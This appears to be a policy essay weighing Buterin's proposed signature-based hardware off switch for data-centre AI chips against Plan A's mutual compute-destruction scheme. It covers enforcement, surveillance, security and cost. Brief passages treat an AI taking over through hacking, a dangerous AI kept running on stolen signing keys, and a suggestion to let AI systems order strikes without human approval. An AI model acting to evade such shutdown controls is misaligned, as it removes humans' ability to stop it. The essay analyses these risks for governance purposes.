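### Can a military get an exemption?

Buterin claims that building the switch into hardware makes it difficult to exempt particular users. He argues that governments would be much more likely to end up exempting militaries if they relied on a legal order to shut down. He is right about chips that already contain the component, because a defence ministry can't obtain a special signature for its own data centre, and a law in its favour doesn't change which signatures the chips accept.

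But a ministry that planned ahead could still order chips without the component, if it found a factory willing to make them. The hardware therefore makes it hard for a state to exempt its chips after they are made, but the few states that control a factory or can pressure one could exempt theirs beforehand. Those are mostly the states whose militaries decentralists have most reason to worry about.

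The more compute a pause shuts down, the greater the advantage from such a secret stock. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. The co-author thinks an American project could divert a similar share. Half a percent would be half of everything still running if a pause cut the world's compute by 99 percent, or a twentieth if it cut 90 percent. The estimate assumes that Plan A's registries and audits are in place, and Buterin's random inspections might miss more.

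Random inspection matters most at military sites, but it is also hardest there because few militaries would want foreigners examining their computers. Friedman lists inspection of military-linked infrastructure among the questions a US-China deal would have to settle, and thinks China's political system is poorly suited to truthful disclosure about it.

States would have to agree on what counts as "industrial-scale" hardware before any factory added the component, and they could openly exclude military chips from the definition. The signatures can't prevent an exemption written into the treaty. Other governments would at least see the exemption and could refuse to sign the treaty.

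### Plan A's two-party halt

Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing would each have the power to stop chips. Astral Codex Ten says they would eventually do this through cryptographic software in the chips, and use cruder kill switches until that technology was ready. Forethought says each side's chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from the other to keep running. The US would also put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, where the US could do the same.

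The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. It is meant to make cheating pointless. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that the sites are distant so that the owner, unable to defend them, would wreck the chips and leave instead of fighting a war over them.

In the comment that Zvi reprints, Buterin says that mutual destruction, if it works, lets "one of 2-5 actors" trigger a global compute winter. He thinks this is a big improvement on letting a few actors cut off people they consider "baddies" while exempting themselves. He adds that some kinds of pause button concentrate power far more than others.

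But Plan A's messages, as Forethought describes them, are selective. If China stops sending them, American chips stop and Chinese ones keep running, so a compute winter follows only if Washington retaliates. Under Buterin's own design, a signer's refusal stops every covered chip at once, including the signer's own, whatever anyone else decides.

Forethought also doubts that either government would carry out its threat. If the US broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres, expecting to lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. Destroying them would certainly do enormous harm to China's own citizens and companies, and might leave it further behind. Forethought expects heavy lobbying against such a step, and points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips. Buterin's signers would face similar pressure in an emergency,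 so the illustrative 20 percent chance that each one wrongly signs may be too low. As one fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, which would move the power to whoever programs and checks those systems.

Buterin's signatures have a clear advantage if somebody makes a mistake. Friedman warns that exposed data centres could tempt a government to seize them, strike first, or destroy them during a false alarm. A missing signature damages nothing, and the chips can restart once the signers send a new message. However, a halt is also easier to threaten when it can be reversed.

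The schemes also differ in how they would cope with more participants. Forethought asks where Europe would put its data centres if it caught up with the US and China. Some would presumably have to be within China's reach, so the US would have to rely on China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cheat together. Buterin's switch avoids this problem because withholding a signature stops chips wherever they are.

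Plan A is less centralised in everyday regulation. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a system with no single global regulator, where each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could check what the others were doing. But Astral Codex Ten says that states other than the US and China would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They could set rules for their own firms but would not have an equal say in the limits that the two powers agreed on.

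### States that refuse to join

When Buterin proposed the soft pause, one reader objected that it was naive without military enforcement, and that such enforcement clearly wasn't going to happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin replied that the task was daunting, but so was nearly every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. He thought his was less difficult than other pauses because the hardware enforces it. Governments would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began, and a state that later wanted to cheat would need months of preparation to manufacture new chips, rather than secretly flipping a few switches.

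This is a good answer to the fear that members would back out at the last minute. But a delay of months is shorter than a pause of one to two years. A state that controlled a suitable factory and needed six months to start producing uncontrolled chips would have six to eighteen months of the pause left to use them. It could also start preparing before the pause.

The reply also doesn't address states that never joined. Buterin accepts that gap for small countries, but the pause fails if a state that refuses to join is large or makes its own AI chips, as China does.

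A state without such factories would be easier to influence, because members could refuse to sell it chips that lacked the component. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the chip supply chain is so concentrated and complex that monitoring a few key suppliers would prevent secret ones from forming. Refusing sales would let members enforce the rule without soldiers, but it would also be an export control, so they would have to discriminate against outsiders to protect a switch that treats everyone equally.

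Other supporters of a halt accept that enforcement may have to go further. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) discusses a treaty against large-scale AI training and considers measures against violators ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure. A decentralist would find it hard to support a coalition that bombs data centres in countries that never agreed to its rules. Buterin avoids this by letting small states refuse to join, but his scheme can do without military force only if every state with a large chip industry joins voluntarily.

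### How decentralised is the result?

The answer depends on which of Buterin's three kinds of decentralisation is meant. Architecturally, the data centres stay where they are, but they now all depend on a signing service. If chips need signatures from all three signers, that service can't tolerate the failure of any signer, but if they need only two of the three, it could tolerate one failure.

The switch would make the world's AI hardware more logically centralised, meaning that it would behave more like a single machine. If a broken cable cut off a country today, its data centres could keep running. With the switch, they would stop within a week unless someone delivered the signatures by another route. This centralisation would probably not trouble Buterin much. When he discusses funding public goods in the 2025 essay, he asks for systems that are "credibly neutral" (visibly fair to everyone)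 and decentralised both architecturally and politically, but he doesn't mention logical decentralisation. Device-independent signatures are credibly neutral because anyone can check that every chip receives the same message.

Adding key holders does not necessarily make power more politically decentralised. If all three bodies must approve before chips can keep running, it is harder for somebody to keep dangerous AI running than it would be with one body, but three organisations, rather than one, can each stop everyone else's computers. Today an owner can run a chip without asking any of them, and stopping most of the world's AI hardware would require many governments or companies to act together. If all three had to approve, one organisation could stop it by staying silent for a week.

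Requiring two of three signatures would prevent any single body from holding that power, which gives decentralists good reason to prefer it. On the illustrative figures, however, the pause would then fail in about one emergency in ten.

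## How much surveillance would the switch require?

Sending out the weekly signatures requires almost no information about anybody. Ensuring that nearly every industrial AI chip contains the component that checks those signatures requires much more, though mostly about factories, companies and buildings. Much of the public argument is about going further and monitoring what the chips compute, which Plan A includes but Buterin's switch does not need.

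### Running the switch

The signatures travel one way, so a chip doesn't have to identify itself or confirm that it received them, much as a radio can pick up a time signal without the broadcaster knowing who is listening.

Device-independent signatures protect privacy as well as equal treatment. If each chip needed its own signature, the signers would have to keep a list of chips and could see which ones asked for permission each week. With one message for everybody, they don't need to know how many chips exist. The blockchain proof that Buterin offers as an option wouldn't reveal who used the message, because it covers only what the signers published.

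Whoever runs the server that distributes the message could still log the network addresses that fetch it and learn roughly where covered hardware is. Hardware operators could avoid this by getting a copy from someone else or from a satellite broadcast, since a copied signature works as well as the original. A data centre with 100,000 chips would also need to fetch the message only once.

So far, people who object to data collection or to inventories of property have very little to complain about, but the objection to outside control is as strong as ever.

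### Finding out which chips contain it

Buterin says little about enforcement beyond suggesting random inspection, which can detect missing components with a fairly small sample. If 1 percent of the chips on a list lack the component, an inspector who checks *n* chips at random finds at least one without it with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That probability reaches 95 percent at about 300 chips, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. If only 0.5 percent lack the component, the inspector needs to check about 600.

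A cheater wouldn't scatter the bad chips at random. The bigger weakness is the list itself, because inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't on it. Finding unlisted chips takes other measures, and each of them creates records.

**Factory inspection** comes first. Inspectors would confirm that each chip design includes the component and compare the number of chips a factory makes with the number it declares. They would learn a few firms' commercial secrets but nothing about the people who use the chips. Governments would need no further records of new chips if factories never cheated and owners never tampered with their hardware. They would want more records because factories can secretly ship undeclared chips and older chips lack the component.

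**A chip registry** would track chips after they leave the factory. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, written before the 2024 US election, predicted that an American registry would reduce chip smuggling and show where high-end chips were going. It also warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would run the registry, was badly underfunded and might be unable to enforce it.

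Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing would both know where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten explains that most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use whole power plants' worth of electricity and are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The planners estimate that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

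Buterin's switch may not need such thorough tracing. With a 90 percent cut, a tenth of the world's compute can stay on, so governments could perhaps check the factories and giant sites and leave university clusters and small firms alone. A 99 percent cut would leave only a hundredth on, and the planners estimate that even Plan A's search would miss 1.5 percent of chips. The higher end of Buterin's range would therefore require more monitoring, which gives a decentralist a good reason to settle for 90 percent.

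**Resale rules** keep a registry up to date. At first they would mostly affect companies, but data-centre hardware gets cheap as it ages. One reader of Astral Codex Ten built a home computer from old server parts because they cost less than equally powerful new ones. If a registered AI chip ended up in such a machine, the registry would hold a private person's name and address. Governments could drop old chips from the registry, but they would then lose track of them.

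**Location checks** test whether a registry is accurate. One method is to send a chip a random number and time how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the sender. The United Nations paper lists both coarse and fine location among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. A coarse check might identify the country a chip is in, and a fine one the building. Either check requires the chip to reply and prove its identity, so a government that added location checks to the weekly broadcast would give up the broadcast's anonymity.

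**Random audits** send inspectors into data centres, where they may see the layout, defences and perhaps customers' names. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists a "transparency-security tradeoff" among the challenges of verifying agreements. A record of where the world's AI chips are and how their owners guard them would help thieves and military planners as well as inspectors.

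| Measure | What it records | About whom | Who could read it | Objections that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast signatures | Nothing, except possible download logs | Data-centre operators | Whoever runs the download server | Control of the device |
| Factory inspection | Chip designs and production volumes | A few manufacturers | Inspectors and their governments | Inventory of property |
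| Registry and resale rules | Chips, owners, sites and sales | Companies, and later private buyers of old chips | The national government; under Plan A, the US and China | Inventory; personal data once individuals appear; control if sales need permission |
| Location checks | Each chip's country or building | Chip owners | Whoever runs the checks | Inventory; control if a chip stops after failing a check |
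| Random audits | Machines and layout at selected sites | Operators, perhaps their customers | Inspectors and their governments | Inventory; perhaps personal data |
| Workload inspection | Traffic volumes, or samples of prompts, answers and training data | Operators and possibly everyone who uses their services | Inspectors or the operator's own government, depending on the design | Inventory; control, if rules forbid some uses; personal data, if it covers content |

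The measures lower in the table generally gather more data, but they don't always take more control from owners. For example, the broadcast is the best measure for privacy, but it is also the one that can turn a machine off.

### Looking at what the chips compute

Stopping all chips doesn't require knowing what each one is doing, but Plan A allows some kinds of training and forbids others, so someone has to tell them apart.

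Buterin's signers would still need a reason to start a pause. The triggers he suggested in 2026, such as mass unemployment or a super-pandemic, would be visible to everyone. In his 2025 essay, he described a different warning sign, near-superintelligent AI starting to do things that risk catastrophe. This behavior might appear first inside a company. Signers who wanted to know early would have a motive to ask for access to the company's systems, even though the switch works without that access.

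Engineers have proposed several ways to check workloads without reading everything. The least intrusive uses only metadata. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes limits on communication that require analysing only its amount and rate. This can work because chips training a leading model must exchange data very quickly. Network taps typically collect content. In MIRI's example, a tap system logs the text that users send to a language model and the text it returns, and another cluster reruns the work to confirm that the outputs match.

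*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check content without handing it all to the inspector:

1. Taps on the data centre's cables copy the traffic and compute hashes of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the data.
2. The inspecting side receives only signed hashes, while the operator keeps the originals.
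3. Later, the inspector picks a random sample, and the operator has to enter the matching originals into a secure evaluation environment.
4. That environment checks the sample and releases an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

If privacy-preserving verification worked, an American company could show Chinese inspectors that it had obeyed a limit on training without showing them its models or its customers' conversations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related approach, using hardware that would support private but verifiable reports of a developer's compute use, training data and training techniques. Outside auditors could also test a model without direct access to its weights, the numbers that training produces.

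These methods can't hide a data centre's existence, and its owner still has to answer the agreed questions. They also can't limit what the parties agree to ask. If both governments wanted to, they could probably use the same equipment to check for forbidden conversations as well as forbidden training.

Hashing also conflicts with *zero data retention*, under which a company keeps no record of prompts and answers. Hashing protects users from the inspector, but the operator has to store their data in case of a challenge. A foreign inspector who saw only hashes would learn little, while the company's own government could order it to hand over the originals.

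Encrypted traffic raises a similar problem. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* suggests key escrow, retroactive zero-knowledge proofs or something similar. Key escrow means leaving a copy of a decryption key with someone else, who could then read whatever it protects. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that, but *A system overview* would adopt them only "if and when they become viable".

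The taps are not ready either. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions, including whether the light signal needs amplifying after a splitter divides it and whether manufacturers could make enough hardware in time. It recommends starting with a demonstration on inference alone. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for Plan A's monitoring technology, which seems optimistic for equipment that two rival governments would have to trust.

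In the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one comment proposes sampling cables at random when training is spread over several data centres. It calls this "basically a 'panopticon'" because the operator can't predict which cable the inspector will choose. The intended targets are companies, but some verification proposals also rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. These gather information about particular people, and hashing doesn't limit that.

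### Alexander's defence of Plan A

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to Plan A, argues that the plan's chip rules are ordinary industrial regulation. Besides following the registration, inspection and resale rules, data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Data centres that trained AI would have to list basic information, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, and somebody would have to be able to prove that these data centres ran the code they claimed to run.

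He separates a rule's direct effects from the effects of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly stops people who enjoy it from getting it. Enforcing the ban led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports, and to cartels and paramilitaries abroad. People who fear a surveillance state are presumably worried about enforcement effects like these, and he asks why extra paperwork for chip factories and cloud companies would produce them.

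He guesses that the direct effect would be to raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, so that decline would cancel out the increase within months.

For the indirect effects, Alexander compares AI chips with controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Their manufacturers register with the US government and accept inspections. Pharmacies do the same, and must also show that they are secure and enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Doctors and patients put up with forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and he sees no sign that the rules have turned life into a panopticon. There are fewer chip factories than Xanax factories, and they belong to bigger companies, so he expects them to be even easier to regulate.

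He concludes that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of annoyance among American industries to about the 95th. A footnote gives three estimates: his own (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th) and one from the AI model Claude Fable (60th to 97th). His conclusion matches none of them, and he doesn't explain how he got it. All the estimates would still place chips among the more tightly regulated industries. But a ranking by strictness doesn't measure surveillance, since a hygiene rule can be extremely strict without giving the government any information about a factory's customers.

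Alexander also argues that critics overlook existing surveillance. Banks know whom their customers pay and report suspicious transactions, chip makers must check their customers, and OpenAI staff can read worrying conversations. He says Plan A would give AI users more privacy because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. He expects nobody to adopt the plan until the danger is much clearer, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. Until then, its supporters want only low-risk steps that governments could reverse.

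### Replies to the defence

The reader with the home computer feared losing, or having to register, a powerful workstation rather than a laptop or phone, and objected to any built-in restriction on what owners can do with their own machines. The reader would accept the plan only if it were limited to hardware too powerful to run at home, with a threshold that rose as technology improved. Buterin's exemption for consumer devices largely meets this objection for as long as the exemption lasts, though a second-hand data-centre chip used at home would still need the weekly signature.

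The same reader replied that existing surveillance is also bad and doesn't justify adding more. Alexander has a good case against people who accept bank checks but call a chip registry tyranny, since they owe an explanation of the difference, but not against people who oppose both. He mentions that the cryptocurrency movement tried to dismantle financial surveillance, and that movement includes many of the people d/acc is meant to persuade.

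Ramez Naam, a critic whom Zvi quotes, says that Plan A's proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Zvi replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a world where AI advances at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. This is a fair criticism of Naam's baseline, and it bears on whether the plan's intrusions are justified, but it doesn't address how large they would be. The worry about searches is much more serious for taps that could expose private conversations than for a register of factories.

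*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on those taps. It argues that Plan A would put nearly all AI inference where governments could physically read it as plain text. If people come to use AI for business, engineering and politics, governments would have access to almost everything they do. The paper compares this to giving the government access to every file on a person's computer.

The critic also finds the promise of zero data retention weak. According to the critique, Plan A caps it worldwide at the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, or 100,000 "H100-equivalents". Another 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably keeps some records, and 100 billion with no such guarantee. If all three caps were full, about one unit in a million would have the complete guarantee and one in a thousand the partial one. People who wanted more privacy could not run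 new open-weight models on their own servers, because Plan A bans training them.

One of Plan A's authors answered that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. He added that the plan would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban and with far more zero retention. That concession helps the plan because governments could drop its most intrusive parts, but it also makes those parts harder to defend as necessary.

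Other commenters asked what would change, since the US government can in theory already read conversations on large companies' servers. One reply was that the government, if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, can currently compel a company to hand over recorded conversations, whereas direct access through hardware would bypass the company. Another commenter hoped that companies in several countries would compete on privacy, and that European governments would audit one another's AI services to protect state secrets. The critic doubted that foreigners would get the same protection.

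The critic is right about enforcement. Under Plan A, each government has a strong motive to check that the other isn't secretly training AI, and can destroy the other's chips if it is. But it has little motive to check whether the other is reading its own citizens' conversations. Buterin's switch has no taps, so it avoids this objection as long as governments build it separately from a scheme like Plan A.

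### Does the comparison with medicines hold?

The comparison with medicine regulation mostly holds for factories and a registry of companies. The medicine rules are more intrusive in one respect, since the pharmacy database contains private facts about patients, whereas a chip registry would mainly list corporations. Alexander says that most people outside the Xanax factories weren't affected "in any way", which is hard to reconcile with a database of customers.

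Inspecting workloads is more intrusive than inspecting a pill factory, because an inspector who can read a data centre's traffic may learn what millions of people asked, wrote and planned.

Alexander also separates medicines from cocaine more neatly than American law does. The Controlled Substances Act covers both, and the Drug Enforcement Administration registers pill factories and raids traffickers. Registration did not stop enormous numbers of opioid painkillers from reaching the illegal market, and states responded partly by expanding their prescription databases. Whether enforcement stays mild seems to depend less on registration than on how much people want the product and how easily they can hide it.

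AI chips do well on that test in normal times. They are expensive, few people want one at home, and anyone who runs thousands of them needs a large building and a lot of electricity. During a pause, with 90 to 99 percent of compute gone and demand as high as before, a chip without the component could sell for many times its usual price, and it would be small enough to carry in a bag. Enforcement that might resemble the regulation of Xanax while the switch is idle could then become more like the policing of cocaine. Governments that had only inspected factories might start searching for smuggled chips, at a time when they believed a catastrophe was close.

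## Would building it into chips make computing less secure?

A security engineer could trust all three signers and still object to the switch, because it would put the same stopping mechanism into most of the world's AI chips and give anyone who wanted to cause a worldwide outage a single target. This objection draws on d/acc's own principles, since Buterin calls minimising central points of control a key d/acc goal. He also lists hacking first among the ways an AI might take over the world, and offers cyber-defence as the answer to it.

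### Ways for one mechanism to fail

Thieves could copy the signing keys, engineers could leave a flaw in the component, a government could coerce a signer, or the weekly message could fail to arrive. These failures have different consequences because Buterin's chips stop when their permission runs out, without needing an order to stop.

A thief who copied all three keys could sign messages during a pause and keep covered chips running, including any that a dangerous AI was using. The thief couldn't use the copies to halt chips, because the real signers would go on signing. To cause a halt, an attacker would have to destroy keys or keep their holders from using them. Doing this to one key would be enough if chips need all three signatures.

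Signers who discovered that their keys had been stolen could replace them on chips that accept updates, but an attacker who captured the update process could also install keys. On chips that don't accept updates, the stolen keys would keep working for as long as the hardware lasts.

A design flaw could make the component accept a forged message or reject a genuine one. The component also needs a clock to measure the week, and a faulty clock could stop a chip whose permission was still valid. Normally a bug in one company's product hurts that company's customers, who can switch to a rival. If every manufacturer used the same component, a bug in it could stop the rivals' chips at the same time.

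Failed delivery is the easiest problem to guard against, since operators can copy the message from one another. A fire or strike at a signer's office would be more serious, since there would be no message to copy. A government could also cause a halt by forcing one signer to stay silent, without breaking into any computer.

### The Clipper chip

Critics of built-in controls often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993. It would have encrypted phone calls strongly while letting investigators decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies were each to hold half of it. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could keep the strong encryption but block the government's access by attaching a bogus version of the data that investigators needed. This worked because the checksum protecting that data was only 16 bits long and so had just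 65,536 possible values.

Splitting the keys between agencies did not prevent this, because the flaw was in another part of the design. A similar flaw in the off switch would let chips keep running during a pause.

The government eventually abandoned Clipper. Two decades later, officials again asked for guaranteed access to encrypted data, and fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, responded in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They opposed requiring companies to build their products so that law enforcement can always get at the data ("exceptional access"). Some of their objections apply to the off switch much better than others.

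They argued that exceptional access would impede good security practice. M3AAWG, an industry group against online abuse, highlighted this point when it gave the report an award. Modern messaging systems discard their keys after use so that a later theft can't expose past messages, and an access requirement would force companies to keep those keys. This objection doesn't apply to the switch, which doesn't need anyone's decryption keys.

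Abelson and colleagues also expected access requirements to introduce security flaws that are hard to detect. That concern applies less to the switch than to a rule covering millions of different apps, because each chip would check one short message in the same way.

Two other objections also apply here, almost unchanged. Whoever holds the access keys becomes a target for criminals and foreign spies, and so would the signers. It is also unclear how anyone would govern such a system worldwide, or make sure it respected human rights and the rule of law.

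The switch differs most from Clipper in what a successful attacker gains. Someone who captured Clipper's keys could have listened to calls secretly for years, and that loss of privacy could not have been undone. The switch doesn't decrypt anything. Data-centre operators would notice a wrongful halt immediately, and it would end when their chips received valid signatures. But an attacker could use the switch to shut down data centres, whereas Clipper's keys could not have shut down the telephone network.

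### Nvidia and the H20

The best-known attempt to apply the Clipper lesson to AI chips is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber. Reber wrote that kill switches and backdoors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case it decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. He argued that secure systems have several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can shut them down.

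A switch that needs all three signatures clearly breaks that last rule. But much of the statement concerns controls that disable a chip without its user's knowledge and consent. Users would know about Buterin's switch because it would be public, but that wouldn't give them a say in when it was used.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to deny that its chips contained such controls. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company. The dispute concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the Cyberspace Administration of China claimed that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, but Nvidia denied it.

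Nvidia wants Chinese customers, so it has a strong incentive to say that kill switches are always a bad idea. That incentive is a poor reason to dismiss the argument, because cryptographers who don't sell chips had been making much the same one about built-in controls since the 1990s.

In the H20 dispute, Beijing objected to a control that it thought Americans held, so it might find a global switch with international signers more acceptable. But Chinese officials would still have to believe that an American chip contained no hidden mechanism besides the public one.

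### What became of the Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have since moved towards tracking chips and away from disabling them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, at first planned to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting up, as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill* reported in 2025.

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, focused on chips' location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the White House supported the idea that July, when its AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, says that a draft of the bill excluded consumer hardware, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and required the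 commerce secretary to ensure that the new mechanisms added no exploitable weaknesses. By March 2026, according to *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, which campaigns for the bill, a clause ensured that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips function.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing,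 and Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more believable. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers could choose to install. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a customer suspected of supplying China strengthened support for export controls in November 2026. At the end of that month, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use the software to verify which chips they had and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

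The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gave the department a year to write the final rule, which could require a report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed had approved adding the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

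A chip that fails this kind of location check keeps running, so the check doesn't create a risk of a global halt and can't serve as an off switch. Congress would have to pass a different law to require Buterin's component, and would probably have to drop the clause that FDD Action describes. However, the act's history is only weak evidence that a kill switch would be insecure, because its sponsors wanted to catch smugglers, which only requires knowing a chip's location, and they also had to placate an industry.

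### Can engineers make it secure enough?

Defenders of the switch can reply to the Clipper comparison that several bodies would hold the keys, that anyone could inspect the design, and that the component would do almost nothing.

Dividing the keys among three signers prevents someone who steals one key from faking permission. It doesn't prevent a wrongful halt unless chips accept fewer than three signatures, which has the drawbacks described in the earlier comparison of signing rules. Each signer could also divide its key among several offices so that, for example, any five of seven could produce its signature. Losing one office then wouldn't expose or destroy the key, but this wouldn't help if the signer itself decided not to sign.

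Public inspection would improve on Clipper, whose encryption method was secret, because outsiders could look for mistakes in the design before any factory used it. Buterin is also optimistic about formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a design meets its specification. However, a correct design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. To check that, inspectors would have to take some finished chips apart and compare the circuits with the design, which is slow and destroys the chips.

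The strongest reply is that the component's function is small and fixed. It has to check three signatures, keep time, and allow or block the chip's work. It doesn't need to read the data that the chip processes or accept remote logins. If engineers gave it no connection to that data, an attacker who defeated it still couldn't use it to spy on anybody. Such a small component is also much easier to verify than an operating system.

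But nobody can repair a component that can't be changed. If researchers found a flaw after manufacturers had shipped ten million chips, the owners would have to replace the hardware or live with the flaw. Allowing software updates would solve that problem but would give attackers a new way in. Engineers could compromise by making everything permanent except the public keys, and by requiring several existing signers to approve any new key. That would be a reasonable design, but not quite as minimal as the device the reply describes.

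### What would an accidental halt cost?

Buterin's proposal covers chips built for data centres, so it is less frightening than a kill switch in everything that contains an Nvidia processor. Nvidia's list of such things includes CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems, casino machines and game consoles. Under the proposal, the processor inside a CT scanner would keep working. If the hospital sends its scans to a data centre for AI analysis, doctors would still get the pictures but lose the analysis. Banks could likewise keep processing payments on ordinary servers but would lose any fraud checks that run on AI chips.

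The harm therefore depends on how many essential services rely on data-centre AI without a backup. There is little good public evidence on this, and the number changes as companies hand over more work to AI. A rough financial measure is Gartner's estimate of $3.6 trillion in AI-related revenue through 2030, which comes to about $14 billion a week if spread evenly over five years. Users may lose much more than they pay for AI, especially if people die because a service fails, or they may lose less, since much of the work could wait a week.

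The earlier illustrative figures for a switch that needs all three signatures were a 5.9 percent chance of a wrongful halt each year and a pause that almost always takes effect in an emergency. If a wrongful halt costs $14 billion and the yearly chance of an emergency is 1 percent, the switch is worth having only if a pause prevents more than about $84 billion of harm on average, six times the harm of a wrongful halt. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the threshold is about $840 billion. A disaster that justified stopping the world's AI industry would probably cost far more than either amount. But if a pause averted only one such disaster in ten, the disaster would have to cost ten times these amounts to justify the switch.

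A wrongful halt that lasted a year would cost about $720 billion at the same rate, and the thresholds would rise to roughly $4 trillion and $43 trillion. The risk of accident is therefore a fairly weak argument against the switch if somebody can correct a mistake within days, and a much stronger one if a lost key or an unrepairable flaw can keep chips off for months. So a way to replace keys is probably worth the extra risk of attack it brings.

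These averages assume that wrongful halts are accidents, but an attacker could choose the timing. A government planning a cyberattack might first try to trigger a halt, so that its targets lost whatever AI they used to find intrusions and repair software. The attacker could keep running its own AI on consumer hardware or on chips it had kept outside the scheme. During the halt, the switch would favour attack over defence, the opposite of d/acc's aim. A justified pause would also take those tools away from defenders, but it would do more damage to a runaway AI that needed data centres to operate.

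## Can the switch stay limited to large data centres as AI gets cheaper?

The exemption for consumer devices makes the switch much easier for decentralists to accept, but it also limits how long the switch will be effective. If a laptop can match today's supercomputers in about five years, as Buterin expects, a pause that exempts laptops will eventually do little to stop an AI that needs only a laptop.

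Five years may be too short for AI training to move onto portable hardware. An older forecast by CNAS, an American security think tank, is that the cost of training a model of a given ability will fall about 1,000-fold in five years. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest data centres then held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. A thousandth of that is 300 chips, or about $12 million of hardware, which a university might own but a person could not carry. The cost of running a finished model is falling much faster. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the price of AI output falls about 40-fold a year. People might therefore be able to run a dangerous AI on a laptop long before they could train one on it.

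### How soon could better algorithms cancel a pause?

Suppose a pause divides the available compute by *c*, and better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given result by *g* each year. Developers can do as much as before the pause once *g* to the power *t* equals *c*, which takes *t* years:

*t* = ln(*c*) / ln(*g*)

A 90 percent cut makes *c* equal to 10, and a 99 percent cut makes it 100.

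| Yearly gain from algorithms (*g*) | Time to make up a 90 percent cut | Time to make up a 99 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

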